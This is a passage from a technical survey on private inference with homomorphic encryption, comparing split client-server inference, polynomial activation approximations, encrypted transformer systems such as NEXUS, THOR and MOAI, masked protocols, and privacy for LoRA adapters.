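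Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, measured the client's share of the running time in a much larger computation. They used a 12-block transformer to classify a stretch of DNA. The encrypted evaluation took 6,595 seconds, of which the client's steps, run without a GPU, took 956, or 14.5%. They expect this share to shrink in wider networks, because doubling the width doubles the values the client must process but quadruples the weights the server must multiply.

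Both parties ran in a single process, so these times include no network transfer. The client made 857 encryption or decryption calls per block. Many of these calls are independent, so the parties could group them into about four round trips per block, or about 60 in total, including the steps between blocks. At 50 milliseconds each, these would add only 3 seconds.

Traffic would be a far greater problem. At these settings, a fresh ciphertext takes up about 15 megabytes, and the client creates 766 of them per block. It would have to upload about 135 gigabytes for one prediction, which would take three hours at 100 megabits per second, longer than the computation. Encrypting with a smaller modulus where few operations follow would reduce the upload, but Galanopoulos and colleagues did not test this.

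Hardware research still concentrates on the server, according to *A Combined Streaming FPGA Architecture for Client-Side CKKS Encoding and Encryption* (2026). The paper's design converts numbers to polynomials and encrypts them on one chip, which avoids moving data through external memory between the two steps. *DNA-HHE* (2025) places its accelerator close to the device's network card, because moving ciphertexts between the two accounted for 16.7% to 50.6% of the latency overhead on the device.

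DNA-HHE can also switch to hybrid homomorphic encryption when the connection is slow. The client then encrypts its data with an ordinary cipher, which produces much smaller ciphertexts, and the server converts them to homomorphic ones without decrypting them. This works well for a single upload, but in split inference the server would have to repeat the slow conversion at every layer, and its replies would be no smaller.

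### Networks with fewer activations

A network's designer can reduce round trips by using fewer activation layers, and traffic by using fewer values in each layer.

Bian, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *NASS*, automated the design for Gazelle-type protocols. Their software proposes a network, trains it, estimates its running time and traffic under encryption, and uses a score that combines these with accuracy to make the next proposal. After 1,200 proposals and 60 hours, it found a better network for CIFAR-10 than the one used to test Gazelle:

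| | Gazelle's network | Network found by NASS |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| Time | 16.4 s | 8.0 s |
| Traffic | 1,815 MB | 977 MB |

The times and traffic are estimates for both networks. Bian and colleagues preferred their own estimates because they considered Gazelle's published figures not entirely reliable. The network needs more than 120,000 ReLUs. At 551 milliseconds per 10,000, the figure they take from Gazelle, these alone would take over 6.6 seconds, yet Juvekar and colleagues reported an online time of 3.56 seconds for the whole network. (The 551 milliseconds cover only the offline phase, and the online phase takes even longer per ReLU.)

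Most of the improvement probably comes from narrower layers. The first two convolutions have 24 and 48 filters instead of 64 each, so if they preserve the image size, they produce about 74,000 activations instead of 131,000. This reduction saves a lot of work with garbled circuits. In split inference, narrower layers would reduce the number of ciphertexts, but removing one convolution would save only one round trip.

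Bian and colleagues also found that small changes to a network can greatly affect computation and traffic. If a ciphertext has 1,024 slots, a layer with 1,025 inputs needs twice as much of both as one with 1,024. A designer who knows the slot count can avoid such sizes with almost no loss of accuracy.

Two later methods, DeepReDuce (2021) and Selective Network Linearization (2022), start from an existing network and remove the ReLUs that matter least to its accuracy. In split inference, this saves a round trip only if all of a layer's ReLUs are removed, so that the linear layers on either side merge into one. Otherwise the client still has to process the remaining ReLUs. With a round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds, removing 10 of 49 activation layers would save half a second.

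The merged layer can require more work, however. A layer that maps 1,000 numbers to 100 and another that maps 100 back to 1,000 have 200,000 weights in total, but the merged layer has a million. The server could instead compute the two layers one after the other, but it would need larger ciphertexts to leave room for the extra noise.

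## Polynomial activations that avoid the client

The server can also run the whole network on the encrypted input without involving the client, as in CryptoNets. It can then only add and multiply, so it has to replace every activation function with a polynomial, such as 0.5x + 0.4x².

Xie and colleagues proved in 2014 that if a network's inputs stay within fixed bounds and its activation functions are continuous, some polynomial approximates the whole network as closely as desired. But the polynomial's degree (its highest power) may be enormous. If each of l layers uses a polynomial of degree d, the network has degree d^l. Xie and colleagues therefore recommended low degrees and few layers, and suggested training a shallow, wide network to imitate a deep one.

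### Squaring

In CryptoNets, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues used x² (d = 2) as the activation function. Squaring takes one multiplication, the fewest any nonlinear function needs. It approximates ReLU and the sigmoid poorly, since −3 and 3 both become 9, so the network has to be trained with x² as its activation. On handwritten digits, a network with only two squaring layers reached 99% accuracy.

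Deeper networks are harder to train with polynomial activations. Training multiplies the slopes of successive layers together, and while ReLU's slope is never more than 1, the slope of x² is 2x, which has no limit. Repeated squaring also makes the values themselves very large or very small. Squaring 1.5 five times in a row gives about 431,000, and squaring 0.5 five times gives about 0.0000000002. This may be why the GELU-Net group could not get its networks to train with polynomial activations.

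A closer fit to the usual functions helps. *CryptoDL* (2017) approximated ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh (an S-shaped function like the sigmoid, but running from −1 to 1) with low-degree polynomials, trained networks with them and reached 99.52% on MNIST. But MNIST is too easy to tell activations apart. Elkhatib, Sekmen and Hasan (2025), in *PRISM*, list five earlier encrypted systems with polynomials of degree 2 to 5, and all of them score between 99.0% and 99.6%. The earlier systems they list for CIFAR-10, the small color photographs, differ much more:

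| Function replaced | Degree | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 2 | 75.99% | 22,372 s |
| None (squaring) | 2 | 77.59% | 304 s |
| ReLU | 4 | 81.06% | 1,556 s |
| ReLU | 15–27 | 87.9% | 2,892 s |
| Softplus | 7 | 90.37% | Not given |
| ReLU | 16 | 92.43% | 3 hours |

Swish is x times the sigmoid of x, and Softplus, log(1 + e^x), is a smooth version of ReLU. The networks and machines differ from row to row, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the degree. Still, none of these systems got past 82% with a degree below 7. PRISM itself uses a degree-4 polynomial approximation of Softplus. Its abstract gives 94.4% accuracy and 2.42 seconds per image, while its results table gives 89.65% and 17.38 seconds. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Even the lower accuracy would be good for a polynomial of degree 4.

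### Degree, range and depth

PRISM's polynomial for Softplus is

0.738 + 0.5x + 0.0887x² − 0.000685x⁴.

Elkhatib and colleagues fitted the polynomial for inputs between −7 and 7, where its error is at most 0.067. At x = 3 it gives 2.98, against a true value of 3.05. At x = 20 it gives about −63, against a true value of 20. Every polynomial eventually diverges like this, and the server can't detect an out-of-range input because it handles only ciphertexts, so it has to choose in advance a range that no input will leave.

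Within the range, there are two common ways to choose the coefficients. A least-squares fit makes the average squared error as small as possible, and a minimax fit does the same for the largest error. Elkhatib and colleagues started with least squares, giving extra weight to inputs between −3 and 3, where nearly all activations fell, and then adjusted the coefficients to reduce the largest weighted error. With the same degree and range, the largest error was 0.18 for Swish and 0.331 for ReLU. ReLU is the hardest because of its sharp corner at zero, which a smooth curve can follow closely only if its degree is high. (They also report that raising the degree for Softplus to between 6 and 8 reduced the error by less than 15%. That is hard to square with the theory in the same paper, which has the error shrinking about 1.57-fold with every degree.)

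A wider range requires a higher degree. In their paper on the encrypted transformer MOAI, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, cite a result that the degree must grow at least in proportion to the width of the range if the largest error is to stay the same. They also describe a way around it for functions that flatten out, such as tanh. Before applying a polynomial that is accurate up to 5, the server computes

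x − 4x³/675.

This hardly changes small inputs (1 becomes 0.994), but it brings large ones back into the range, so 7.5 becomes 5 and 10 becomes 4.07. The answer is still right because tanh is almost exactly 1 at both 4.07 and 10. Each step can double the range and adds two sequential multiplications.

The server's main burden is multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications it does in a row. To get x²³, it can compute x², x⁴, x⁸ and x¹⁶ in four steps, then combine these powers with x for a total depth of five. In CKKS, each step of depth uses up one "level", a slice of the ciphertext modulus that the server can't get back without bootstrapping. MOAI's levels are about 46 bits each. One layer of its transformer uses 63 levels, so twelve layers use 756, and fitting them all in one ciphertext would take a modulus of nearly 35,000 bits. At 128-bit security, MOAI's polynomials, which have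 65,536 coefficients, allow a modulus of only 1,743 bits. The server could use longer polynomials, which would make every operation slower, or it can bootstrap, as all the large systems do.

Gazelle, whose client refreshes the noise at every layer, manages with 60 bits and 2,048 coefficients.

### Fitting GELU

The obvious polynomial for GELU, or x·Φ(x), comes from its Taylor expansion at zero, which to second order is

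GELU(x) ≈ 0.5x + 0.399x².

| x | Second-order expansion | GELU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 5.09 | 2.996 |
| −3 | 2.09 | −0.004 |

The expansion is fairly accurate at x = 1 but useless at x = 3, where the fourth-order expansion gives −0.30 and the sixth-order one gives 6.98, so a few more terms don't fix it. A Taylor expansion is accurate near one point, but a network needs accuracy across the whole range of inputs. The sigmoid is worse because its expansion at zero diverges for inputs beyond about ±3.14.

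The encrypted transformers use fitted polynomials instead. MOAI writes GELU in terms of tanh, using a standard formula, and approximates the tanh part with a degree-23 minimax polynomial for inputs between −20 and 10, the range that Zhang and colleagues observed in their model. In *THOR*, Moon, Yoo and colleagues apply two least-squares polynomials in sequence. The first, of degree 31, captures the overall shape, and the second, of degree 27, takes the first's output and corrects the remaining errors. Their composition has degree 837, but the server evaluates the two polynomials separately.

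The third approach is to cut GELU into pieces. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*, do this in a system called NEXUS:

- 0 for x up to −4;
- a polynomial of degree 3 from −4 to −1.95;
- a polynomial of degree 6 from −1.95 to 3;
- x itself above 3.

The server can't see x to choose the right piece, so it computes all four and multiplies each by an encrypted bit, which is 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others. It gets the bits by comparing x with each breakpoint, using a polynomial that approximates the sign function. This polynomial is a chain of four polynomials of degree 9, which together push every number toward −1 or 1. Near a breakpoint, the bits for the two neighboring pieces may both be one half, but this is harmless because those pieces agree there.

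Far from the breakpoints, bits that are only approximately 0 can cause large errors, as the MOAI paper points out. For example, if the degree-6 polynomial has a leading coefficient of 0.002, its leading term is 128,000 at x = −20, so a bit of 0.0001 instead of 0 adds about 13 to an answer that should be 0. NEXUS is designed for inputs from −8 to 8, and its paper reports that all inputs fell in that range. MOAI's measurements contradict this for BERT-base, the model both systems run, although differently fine-tuned copies of a model can have different ranges. More accurate bits would fix the problem but need more depth, and GELU already uses 14 levels in NEXUS, compared with 7 in MOAI.

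### Softmax and LayerNorm

A transformer also needs softmax in every layer, and LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Both involve division, which polynomials approximate poorly when the divisor is near zero.

For the exponential in softmax, NEXUS and MOAI use

e^x ≈ (1 + x/256)^256,

which takes only eight squarings. At x = −2 it gives 0.1343, and the true value is 0.1353. To divide by the sum of the exponentials, they use Goldschmidt's method, which builds up 1/a as a product. With e = 1 − a,

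1/a = (1 + e)(1 + e²)(1 + e⁴)(1 + e⁸)…

For a = 0.5, these four factors give 1.99997. For a = 0.01, e is 0.99 and its powers shrink so slowly that the method needs about ten factors. In MOAI's tests, it also needed at least ten rounds, which brings the depth of softmax to 20.

THOR avoids exponentials of large numbers. Its server divides all the scores by a power of two, computes softmax on the smaller numbers, and then repeatedly squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Each repetition has the same effect as doubling the scores before softmax. If two scores give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, squaring gives 0.64 and 0.04, and rescaling gives 0.94 and 0.06, which is what softmax would return for scores twice as large.

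LayerNorm also has a range problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, the formula in NEXUS takes the inverse square root of a number that grows with the cube of the layer's width. For BERT-base, with a width of 768, that number is around 450 million, far outside the range the method supports. MOAI divides by the square or cube of the width before taking the inverse square root.

### Retraining with friendlier functions

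NEXUS, THOR and MOAI all take a trained model as it is, but a provider willing to retrain can choose functions that are easier to compute. Powerformer, published in 2025, replaces softmax with a function based on powers and LayerNorm with a linear function, then trains the altered model to imitate the original. The MOAI paper reruns Powerformer's model with MOAI's own matrix methods. On an A100 GPU, the simpler functions cut the time per text from 284 seconds to 152. Softmax itself accounts for only two of the 132 seconds saved. Bootstrapping accounts for nearly all the rest, falling from 228 seconds to 103 because the simpler functions use fewer levels.

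Retraining can also keep the numbers in range. According to the MOAI paper, the method in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) sets a target range for the output of each part of the transformer and penalizes outputs outside it during training. The provider needs the data and computing power to retrain its model. Another drawback, according to the MOAI paper, is that such methods don't carry over easily to other architectures.

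### Encrypted transformers without a client

The main test case is classifying texts of up to 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. All three systems below use CKKS and approximate GELU and softmax.

| System | Hardware | Time per text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | Four A100 GPUs | 37.3 s, averaged over a batch of 32 | Comparable to unencrypted on three tasks |
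| THOR | One GPU | 10.43 min for a single text | Comparable to unencrypted on one task |
| MOAI | One H200 GPU | 2.36 min, averaged over a batch of 256 | 93.8%, against 93.9% unencrypted (SST-2) |

These times measure different things. NEXUS's time is the sum of separately timed operations. Moon and colleagues and the MOAI paper both say that consecutive steps in NEXUS need the data packed in different ways, and that the NEXUS paper doesn't fully explain how the server converts between them. The MOAI paper adds that the reported time excludes these conversions. THOR was the first of the three to run the model end to end.

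MOAI takes an average of 2.36 minutes per text, but only when it processes a full batch. Like CryptoNets, it fills each ciphertext with numbers from many inputs, here 256 texts. The whole batch takes about ten hours, and a client with a single text would wait about as long. The paper reports a 52.8% reduction in time compared with THOR, using an A100 for both, but it compares MOAI's average for a full batch with THOR's time for one text. MOAI is the better choice for an archive of documents, while THOR is much better for a clinic with one patient's notes.

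MOAI's measurements also show what the approximations cost. Of the 141 seconds per text on the H200:

| Operation | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping between operations | 104.5 |
| Matrix multiplications | 34.6 |
| GELU, softmax and LayerNorm | 2.2 |

The polynomials take under 2% of the running time, but they use most of the levels that bootstrapping has to restore. They also slow down the matrix multiplications, because a ciphertext with more levels left has a larger modulus, which makes each operation on it slower. Each transformer layer contains two linear layers with the same number of weights, one on either side of GELU. The one before GELU has to leave enough levels for it and takes 12.7 seconds, while the one after runs with few levels left and takes 2.5 seconds.

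Designers therefore try to bootstrap when few ciphertexts need it. In NEXUS, the server bootstraps after the linear layer that follows GELU, because that layer reduces the data from 12 ciphertexts to 3. In MOAI, the server bootstraps only the ciphertext that holds the sums in the middle of softmax, which halves the number of levels that earlier steps must leave for softmax.

On BERT-base, MOAI lost only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on three standard tasks, and its errors grew over the first six or seven layers and then leveled off. The same paper applies the method to LLaMA-3-8B, a text generator with 8 billion parameters, whose accuracy fell by 0.4 and 0.6 points on two of the tasks. On RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 84.2% to 82.2%.

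Speed is a greater obstacle for models of this size. The timed operations average 225 seconds in total per 8-token prompt. If the ciphertexts are full, as they are for BERT-base, a batch contains 4,096 such prompts and takes more than ten days. For a single token the average is 27 seconds, but the batch would contain 32,768 tokens and again take about ten days. A chatbot has to finish each token before it can start on the next, so batching doesn't shorten any user's wait.

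*DuetFHE* (2026), a compiler for GPUs, is the newest attempt to reduce the computation that polynomial activations require. It packs two real numbers into each complex slot, as nGraph-HE2 did for linear layers, and shares the nonlinear computation between them. Squaring mixes the two numbers, so a compiler has to separate them again.

### Looking the answer up

TFHE, the scheme for small messages, can compute activation functions exactly. The server already has to bootstrap to remove noise, and in TFHE it can apply any function in the same operation, a technique called programmable bootstrapping. Ko lists neural networks among its uses.

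The server writes a table of the function's values into the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose the possible inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the function is GELU, rounded to one decimal. The polynomial has 16 coefficients, and each value fills a block of four:

| Positions | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

An encrypted 2 corresponds to position 10, and noise may move it to 9 or 11. The server shifts the polynomial by this encrypted amount without learning it (a "blind rotation"), which brings the coefficient at that position to the front. Positions 9 to 11 all hold 2.0, so the noise doesn't change the result. The server then extracts the front coefficient as a new ciphertext with fresh noise.

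The lookup has no approximation error, even for functions with a corner or a jump, such as ReLU and comparison. But the input can take only a small number of values, and each extra bit of precision doubles the table. The network must therefore use heavily rounded activations, which can lower its accuracy even without encryption. In basic TFHE the server also needs one bootstrapping for every activation, whereas one CKKS bootstrapping in MOAI refreshes 32,768 numbers. The MOAI paper mentions a 2025 system, LEAF, that uses this kind of bootstrapping in a transformer, but only for the block of each layer that contains GELU.

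### Compared with split inference

In split inference, the client can compute GELU to full precision for any input, so nobody has to guess the input range in advance. This matters for large language models, which are known to produce and need a few very large activations. Galanopoulos and colleagues, whose client computes every nonlinear function exactly, could use the published weights of their DNA model unchanged. THOR and MOAI can also use published weights unchanged, but their operators have to measure the input ranges first, and later inputs might exceed them.

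Computing the activations without the client protects the weights much better. The client sees only the final scores, or with NEXUS only the most likely label, so it can't solve for the weights layer by layer. It can still try the slower attacks that work on any prediction service. The client's data is also safer. The server receives nothing after the first message, so a malicious server can't use the attacks on client-aided protocols, which exploit the client's replies. However, the client has to accept the circular-security assumption that comes with publishing bootstrapping keys.

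NEXUS needs one exchange of messages and 164 megabytes per text, averaged over a batch. Its paper compares this with BOLT, a masked protocol for transformers that needs 10,509 rounds and 59.6 gigabytes. At 80 milliseconds per round, BOLT would spend 14 minutes on delays alone. Having fewer rounds is less of an advantage over split inference, which needs only about 60 round trips for a transformer of this depth and is limited more by the amount of data it transfers than by delays.

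Split inference's largest gain is in the server's work. If the client refreshed the ciphertexts, MOAI's server could run every linear layer near the bottom level. Judging by the two layers it already runs there, the linear layers would together take about 7 seconds per text instead of the current 141, not counting the products of encrypted matrices in the softmax part of the layer. Smaller parameters would reduce the time further. But a poor implementation can easily lose this advantage. Galanopoulos and colleagues' encrypted evaluation took about ten times as long as THOR, which runs a model with the same number of layers without help from the client.

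## Splitting transformer language models

A transformer consists mostly of blocks with the same structure, and split inference passes data between the client and server several times in each block. A language model runs all its blocks again for every token it generates, so it needs many more round trips than a network that classifies a single image.

### Dividing a block

A transformer block receives a list of numbers for each token. Its attention step updates each list using the others, and a small feed-forward network then processes each list separately.

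For attention, the block multiplies each token's numbers by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between tokens i and j is

qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of a query. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the average of the values under those weights. (In practice, several "heads" do this side by side, each with its own slice of the queries, keys and values.)

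For a block of BERT-base's size, with 768 numbers per token and a text of 128 tokens, the work divides like this:

| Operation | Multiplications per token | Computed by |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Few | Client |
| Query, key and value projections | 1,769,472 | Server |
| Attention scores | 98,304 | Client |
| Softmax | Few | Client |
| Weighted average of the values | 98,304 | Client |
| Output projection | 589,824 | Server |
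| Adding the block's input, LayerNorm | Few | Client |
| First feed-forward matrix | 2,359,296 | Server |
| GELU | Few | Client |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 2,359,296 | Server |

The server does 97% of the multiplications, all of them with weights it holds in cleartext. The query, key and value projections share an input, so they need only one call to the server, and the whole block needs four calls.

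Before the first block, the model looks up each token's embedding vector in a table. Galanopoulos and colleagues perform this lookup before encryption and call private lookup an unsolved problem. If the client does the lookup, it must have a copy of the table, which holds almost a third of the weights in the smallest version of GPT-2.

### Why attention scores are a special case

Suppose each token is a single number, the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3. The attention score between tokens x₁ and x₂ is then 2x₁ · 3x₂ = 6x₁x₂. The server has the 6 in cleartext, but x₁ and x₂ are both encrypted, and additively homomorphic encryption doesn't let it multiply them. The weighted average has the same problem, because the softmax weights and the values both depend on the client's data.

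The simplest solution is to let the client compute attention. The client has to decrypt data for softmax anyway, and attention's matrix multiplications take little time on unencrypted numbers.

Galanopoulos and colleagues instead keep both attention products on the server, using CKKS to multiply ciphertexts by each other. Attention accounts for 1,454 of the 1,506 ciphertext-by-ciphertext multiplications in each block of their DNA model. The client decrypts the scores, computes softmax and returns the weights in 727 ciphertexts. If the client computed attention itself, it could return the result in 13 ciphertexts. That would reduce its uploads from 766 ciphertexts per block to 52, and from about 135 gigabytes per prediction to about 9. The server would also need less room for noise, so the ciphertexts could be smaller.

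Keeping attention on the server hides the queries and keys from the client. But Galanopoulos and colleagues don't claim to protect the weights, and say a determined client could recover them by ordinary regression.

Computing the activations on the client also saved memory in their experiment. A version with polynomial activations completed one block, but its setup for several blocks exceeded the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. The split version ran all twelve blocks in about 10 gigabytes and gave the same label as the unencrypted model on the one input they tested.

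The client has to do more work per token to compute attention as texts get longer. With w numbers per token, a standard block has 12w² weights, each used in one multiplication per token, while attention over T tokens takes up to 2Tw multiplications per token. These counts are equal when T = 6w, which is 4,608 tokens for BERT-base's width and 24,576 for a model of width 4,096. Beyond that length, the client does more multiplications than the server, though on unencrypted numbers.

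### Round trips per token

A model with 32 blocks, a common number for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, needs 4 · 32 = 128 round trips per generated token. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per round trip, that takes 6.4 seconds, not counting computation or data transfer. An answer of 200 tokens would take over 21 minutes. The delays can't overlap even between tokens, because computing each token requires the previous one. If the client and server were in the same data center, with a delay of 1 millisecond, the delays would add up to only 0.13 seconds per token.

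The tokens of a prompt, unlike generated ones, are all known in advance, so they can go through each block together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore needs the same 128 round trips as a prompt of one. A model that only classifies text doesn't generate tokens one by one, so BERT-base, which has 12 blocks, needs 48 round trips per text, or 2.4 seconds of delay.

The client can save the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, so only the newest token has to pass through the server's matrices. It can also batch its own requests. A hospital that summarizes 100 patient records at once gets 100 tokens from each set of 128 round trips, although no single summary finishes sooner. The server can't pack different clients' tokens into one ciphertext, because each client has its own encryption key.

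Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, should help more with a single answer. A small model on the client would guess the next few tokens, and the large model would check them all in one pass. If each pass produced four tokens on average, the delay per token would fall from 6.4 seconds to 1.6.

Besides the length of the prompt, the server can learn roughly how long the answer is by counting the passes.

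### THE-X

*THE-X* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) combines computation on the client with approximations. It replaces GELU with ReLU, which the client computes on decrypted values. Its substitute for softmax also contains a ReLU for the client to compute, along with a small trained network that approximates the division. It replaces LayerNorm with a scale and a shift, which the server can compute. Each block therefore needs two trips to the client instead of four.

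The paper tests BERT-tiny, a model with two blocks and a width of 128, and reports no running times. Scores fell by an average of 1.48 points across seven language tasks. Replacing LayerNorm caused 1.08 points of the drop, replacing GELU 0.25, and replacing softmax 0.09.

The LayerNorm substitute saves round trips, but replacing GELU with ReLU saves nothing, since a client that has decrypted the number can compute either function just as easily. Chen and colleagues built on Intel's nGraph tools, in which the client could already compute ReLU, and this is probably why they made the replacement.

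Hao, Li and colleagues objected in *Iron* that THE-X leaks each nonlinear layer's inputs to the client. *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (2023) and *East* (2023) make the same criticism and warn that the leak may expose the server's model. Chen and colleagues write that all communication is in ciphertext. This is true, but it only protects the user's text from the server and eavesdroppers, because the client holds the key. The client sees fewer intermediate values than in the four-call design, so its equations contain products of several weight matrices instead of single matrices. This probably offers little protection, because a client that knows the products can run the model without the separate matrices.

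### Concrete ML's hybrid models

Zama, a company that sells homomorphic encryption technology, offers split inference for language models in its Concrete ML library. The developer chooses which layers run on the server, and the software deletes their weights from the client's copy of the model. Zama's *Inference* page describes a setup in which the client computes attention and activation functions and the server computes the linear layers.

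In an early test, Zama moved a single attention layer of phi-1.5, a small language model, to the server. This layer held about 1% of the model's weights. For each token, the client sent 20 megabytes and received 60. Generating a token took 2.5 seconds, compared with 50 milliseconds when the whole model ran on the client's machine.

Zama has since reduced the ciphertexts to about four times the size of the unencrypted data. Each token now requires exchanging about 2.2 megabytes for GPT-2 and 18 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The GPT-2 figure is plausible, since the four calls exchange 16 · 768 = 12,288 numbers per block, or about 147,000 over twelve blocks. At 4 bytes per number, a fourfold expansion gives 2.4 megabytes. Computation is still slow, at about 11 seconds per GPT-2 token with a GPU and 300 without one.

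At the same 16 bytes per number, a 32-block model with a width of 4,096 would exchange about 34 megabytes per token. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take 2.7 seconds, less than the 6.4 seconds of delay. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the delay would still be 6.4 seconds, but the transfer would take about 45 minutes. A faster connection would therefore help most when the model reads a prompt, while a closer server would help more when it generates an answer.

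Zama's sample code also treats each linear layer separately. Llama models usually store the query, key and value projections as three layers, and their feed-forward networks have three matrices instead of two. A client that called the server once for each layer would make seven round trips per block, so the software would have to group the calls to reduce this to four.

Zama markets hybrid models partly as a way for developers to protect their weights and monitor usage, since the client needs the server for every token. Zama's *Hybrid models* page advises developers to choose the remote layers carefully and says that larger, deeper models are generally harder to steal. That applies to attackers who see only the final output, but in hybrid mode the client sees the input and output of every remote layer and can solve for its weights. The remote layer of phi-1.5 has 2,048 inputs, so a client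 would need about 2,049 tokens, which would take less than an hour and a half at 2.5 seconds each, though rounding might require some extra tokens. The client could then run the model without the server or further payment.

### Protocols that mask the values

*A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) sets two requirements for a private protocol: the server must learn nothing about the input, and the client must learn nothing about the model beyond what the output reveals. Split inference does not meet the second requirement. Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee and Nimbus try to meet both by keeping every intermediate value as two random shares, one held by each party.

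Masking also makes the attention scores easier to compute. If the server holds q₀ and k₀ and the client holds q₁ and k₁, then

(q₀ + q₁)(k₀ + k₁) = q₀k₀ + q₁k₁ + q₀k₁ + q₁k₀.

Each party computes the product of its own two shares locally. For each mixed product, one party encrypts its share and the other multiplies the ciphertext by its own unencrypted share, so additively homomorphic encryption is enough. Hao and colleagues also extended Cheetah's coefficient packing (Huang, Lu and colleagues) from single vectors to whole matrices, which reduced traffic for matrix multiplication about eightfold.

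Softmax and GELU remain the main problem. *East* attributes about 80% of Iron's running time and 87% of its traffic to nonlinear functions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Nimbus*, measured three systems on one block of BERT-base with 128 tokens, using their own implementation of Iron because its code was not public:

| System | Linear layers | Softmax | GELU | Total traffic | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
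| Iron | 278 MB | 689 MB | 284 MB | 1,251 MB | 183 |
| BumbleBee | 55 MB | 354 MB | 185 MB | 595 MB | 124 |
| Nimbus | 32 MB | 115 MB | 53 MB | 201 MB | 88 |

The totals leave out LayerNorm and the two products in attention. BOLT's published total for a whole model, cited in the NEXUS paper, works out to about 5 gigabytes and 876 rounds per block. That figure covers more operations and comes from a different test, so the comparison is only rough.

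A round here is a message in one direction, so split inference would need eight rounds per block. At Zama's 16 bytes per number, it would send about 25 megabytes, an eighth of Nimbus's traffic. If each message takes 25 milliseconds, the delays for all twelve blocks total 2.4 seconds for split inference and 26 seconds for Nimbus. For a 32-block language model, 88 rounds per block would add about 70 seconds of delay per token.

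Nimbus reduces traffic in the linear layers by reversing the usual roles. The server encrypts its weights once, under its own key, and sends them to the client, which stores them and multiplies them by its shares. The client therefore doesn't have to send an encrypted input for each layer. The encrypted weights take up 180 or 720 megabytes per layer of BERT-base, so a model with 7 billion weights would probably need hundreds of gigabytes. Li and colleagues also assume that the client has about as much computing power as the server, and they tested both on machines with 64 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory.

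Nimbus approximates the nonlinear functions with polynomials that are most accurate where inputs are most common. In one BERT-base layer, most inputs to GELU lie around −3 and fewer than 10% are above zero. A single quadratic is enough between about −2.1 and 0.2. Below that range the approximation is zero, and above it the approximation equals the input. After brief further training, average accuracy on eight language tasks was 0.08 points below the original model's.

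Running times are still long. In *FuseFSS* (2026), BumbleBee without a GPU took 290 seconds to process a 128-token input with BERT and 287 with GPT-2. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, using a protocol that divides the work among three parties instead of two. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) moves the encrypted part of the linear layers to a phase before the client has its input, much as Delphi did for image networks. In Nimbus, however, linear layers account for only 16% of the traffic in the table, so faster nonlinear functions would save more.

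### Public models with private adapters

Many organizations start from a language model with public weights and adapt it to their own data. Some encrypted systems assume that the weights are public. For example, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) protects only the prompt.

A popular way to adapt a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes

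Wx + B(Ax).

If the weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, the adapter's matrix A has 8 rows and its matrix B has 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. What remains secret depends on who owns A and B.

Zama's *Encrypted fine-tuning* page describes the case in which the client owns the adapter weights, A and B. The server computes Wx on encrypted data, and the client computes B(Ax) in the clear and adds the two. Training also propagates errors backwards through each linear layer by multiplying them by the transpose of W, which the server can do under encryption too. Over 99% of the weights can stay on the server, which sees neither the training text nor the adapter. The client can solve for W, but W is public anyway, so split inference suits this case well, although it requires a lot of computation. Zama's *Concrete ML v1.8* announcement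 estimates that training an adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 70 hours and $500 on 100 consumer GPUs. That is about 250 GPU-seconds per token.

When the provider owns the adapter, the roles can be reversed. In *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, the client runs the public model and sends encrypted inputs to the server, which applies only the adapter. This greatly reduces the server's work, and communication takes up most of the time. If the adapters modify only the queries and values, a common choice, one call per block is enough. A 32-block model would need 32 round trips per token, which take 1.6 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. But the client must be able to run the whole base model.

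The adapter is the only part of such a model that the provider can keep secret, and split inference exposes it. The client knows x and decrypts B(Ax). With 4,096 independent inputs, it can compute BA, which is all it needs to use the adapter. A single long document could supply that many tokens. Disguising A and B doesn't help if the client still gets the correct result, and random errors would only slow the client down, as they did in BAYHENN.

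Masking only the adapter's output would not be enough either, because a client that sees Wx + B(Ax) in the clear can subtract Wx to recover B(Ax). The values therefore have to stay masked from the first adapter to the end of the model. A provider could limit the overhead by adapting only the last few blocks. If only the last 4 of 32 blocks had adapters, the client could run the first 28 locally without encryption, and only the rest would need a masked protocol.
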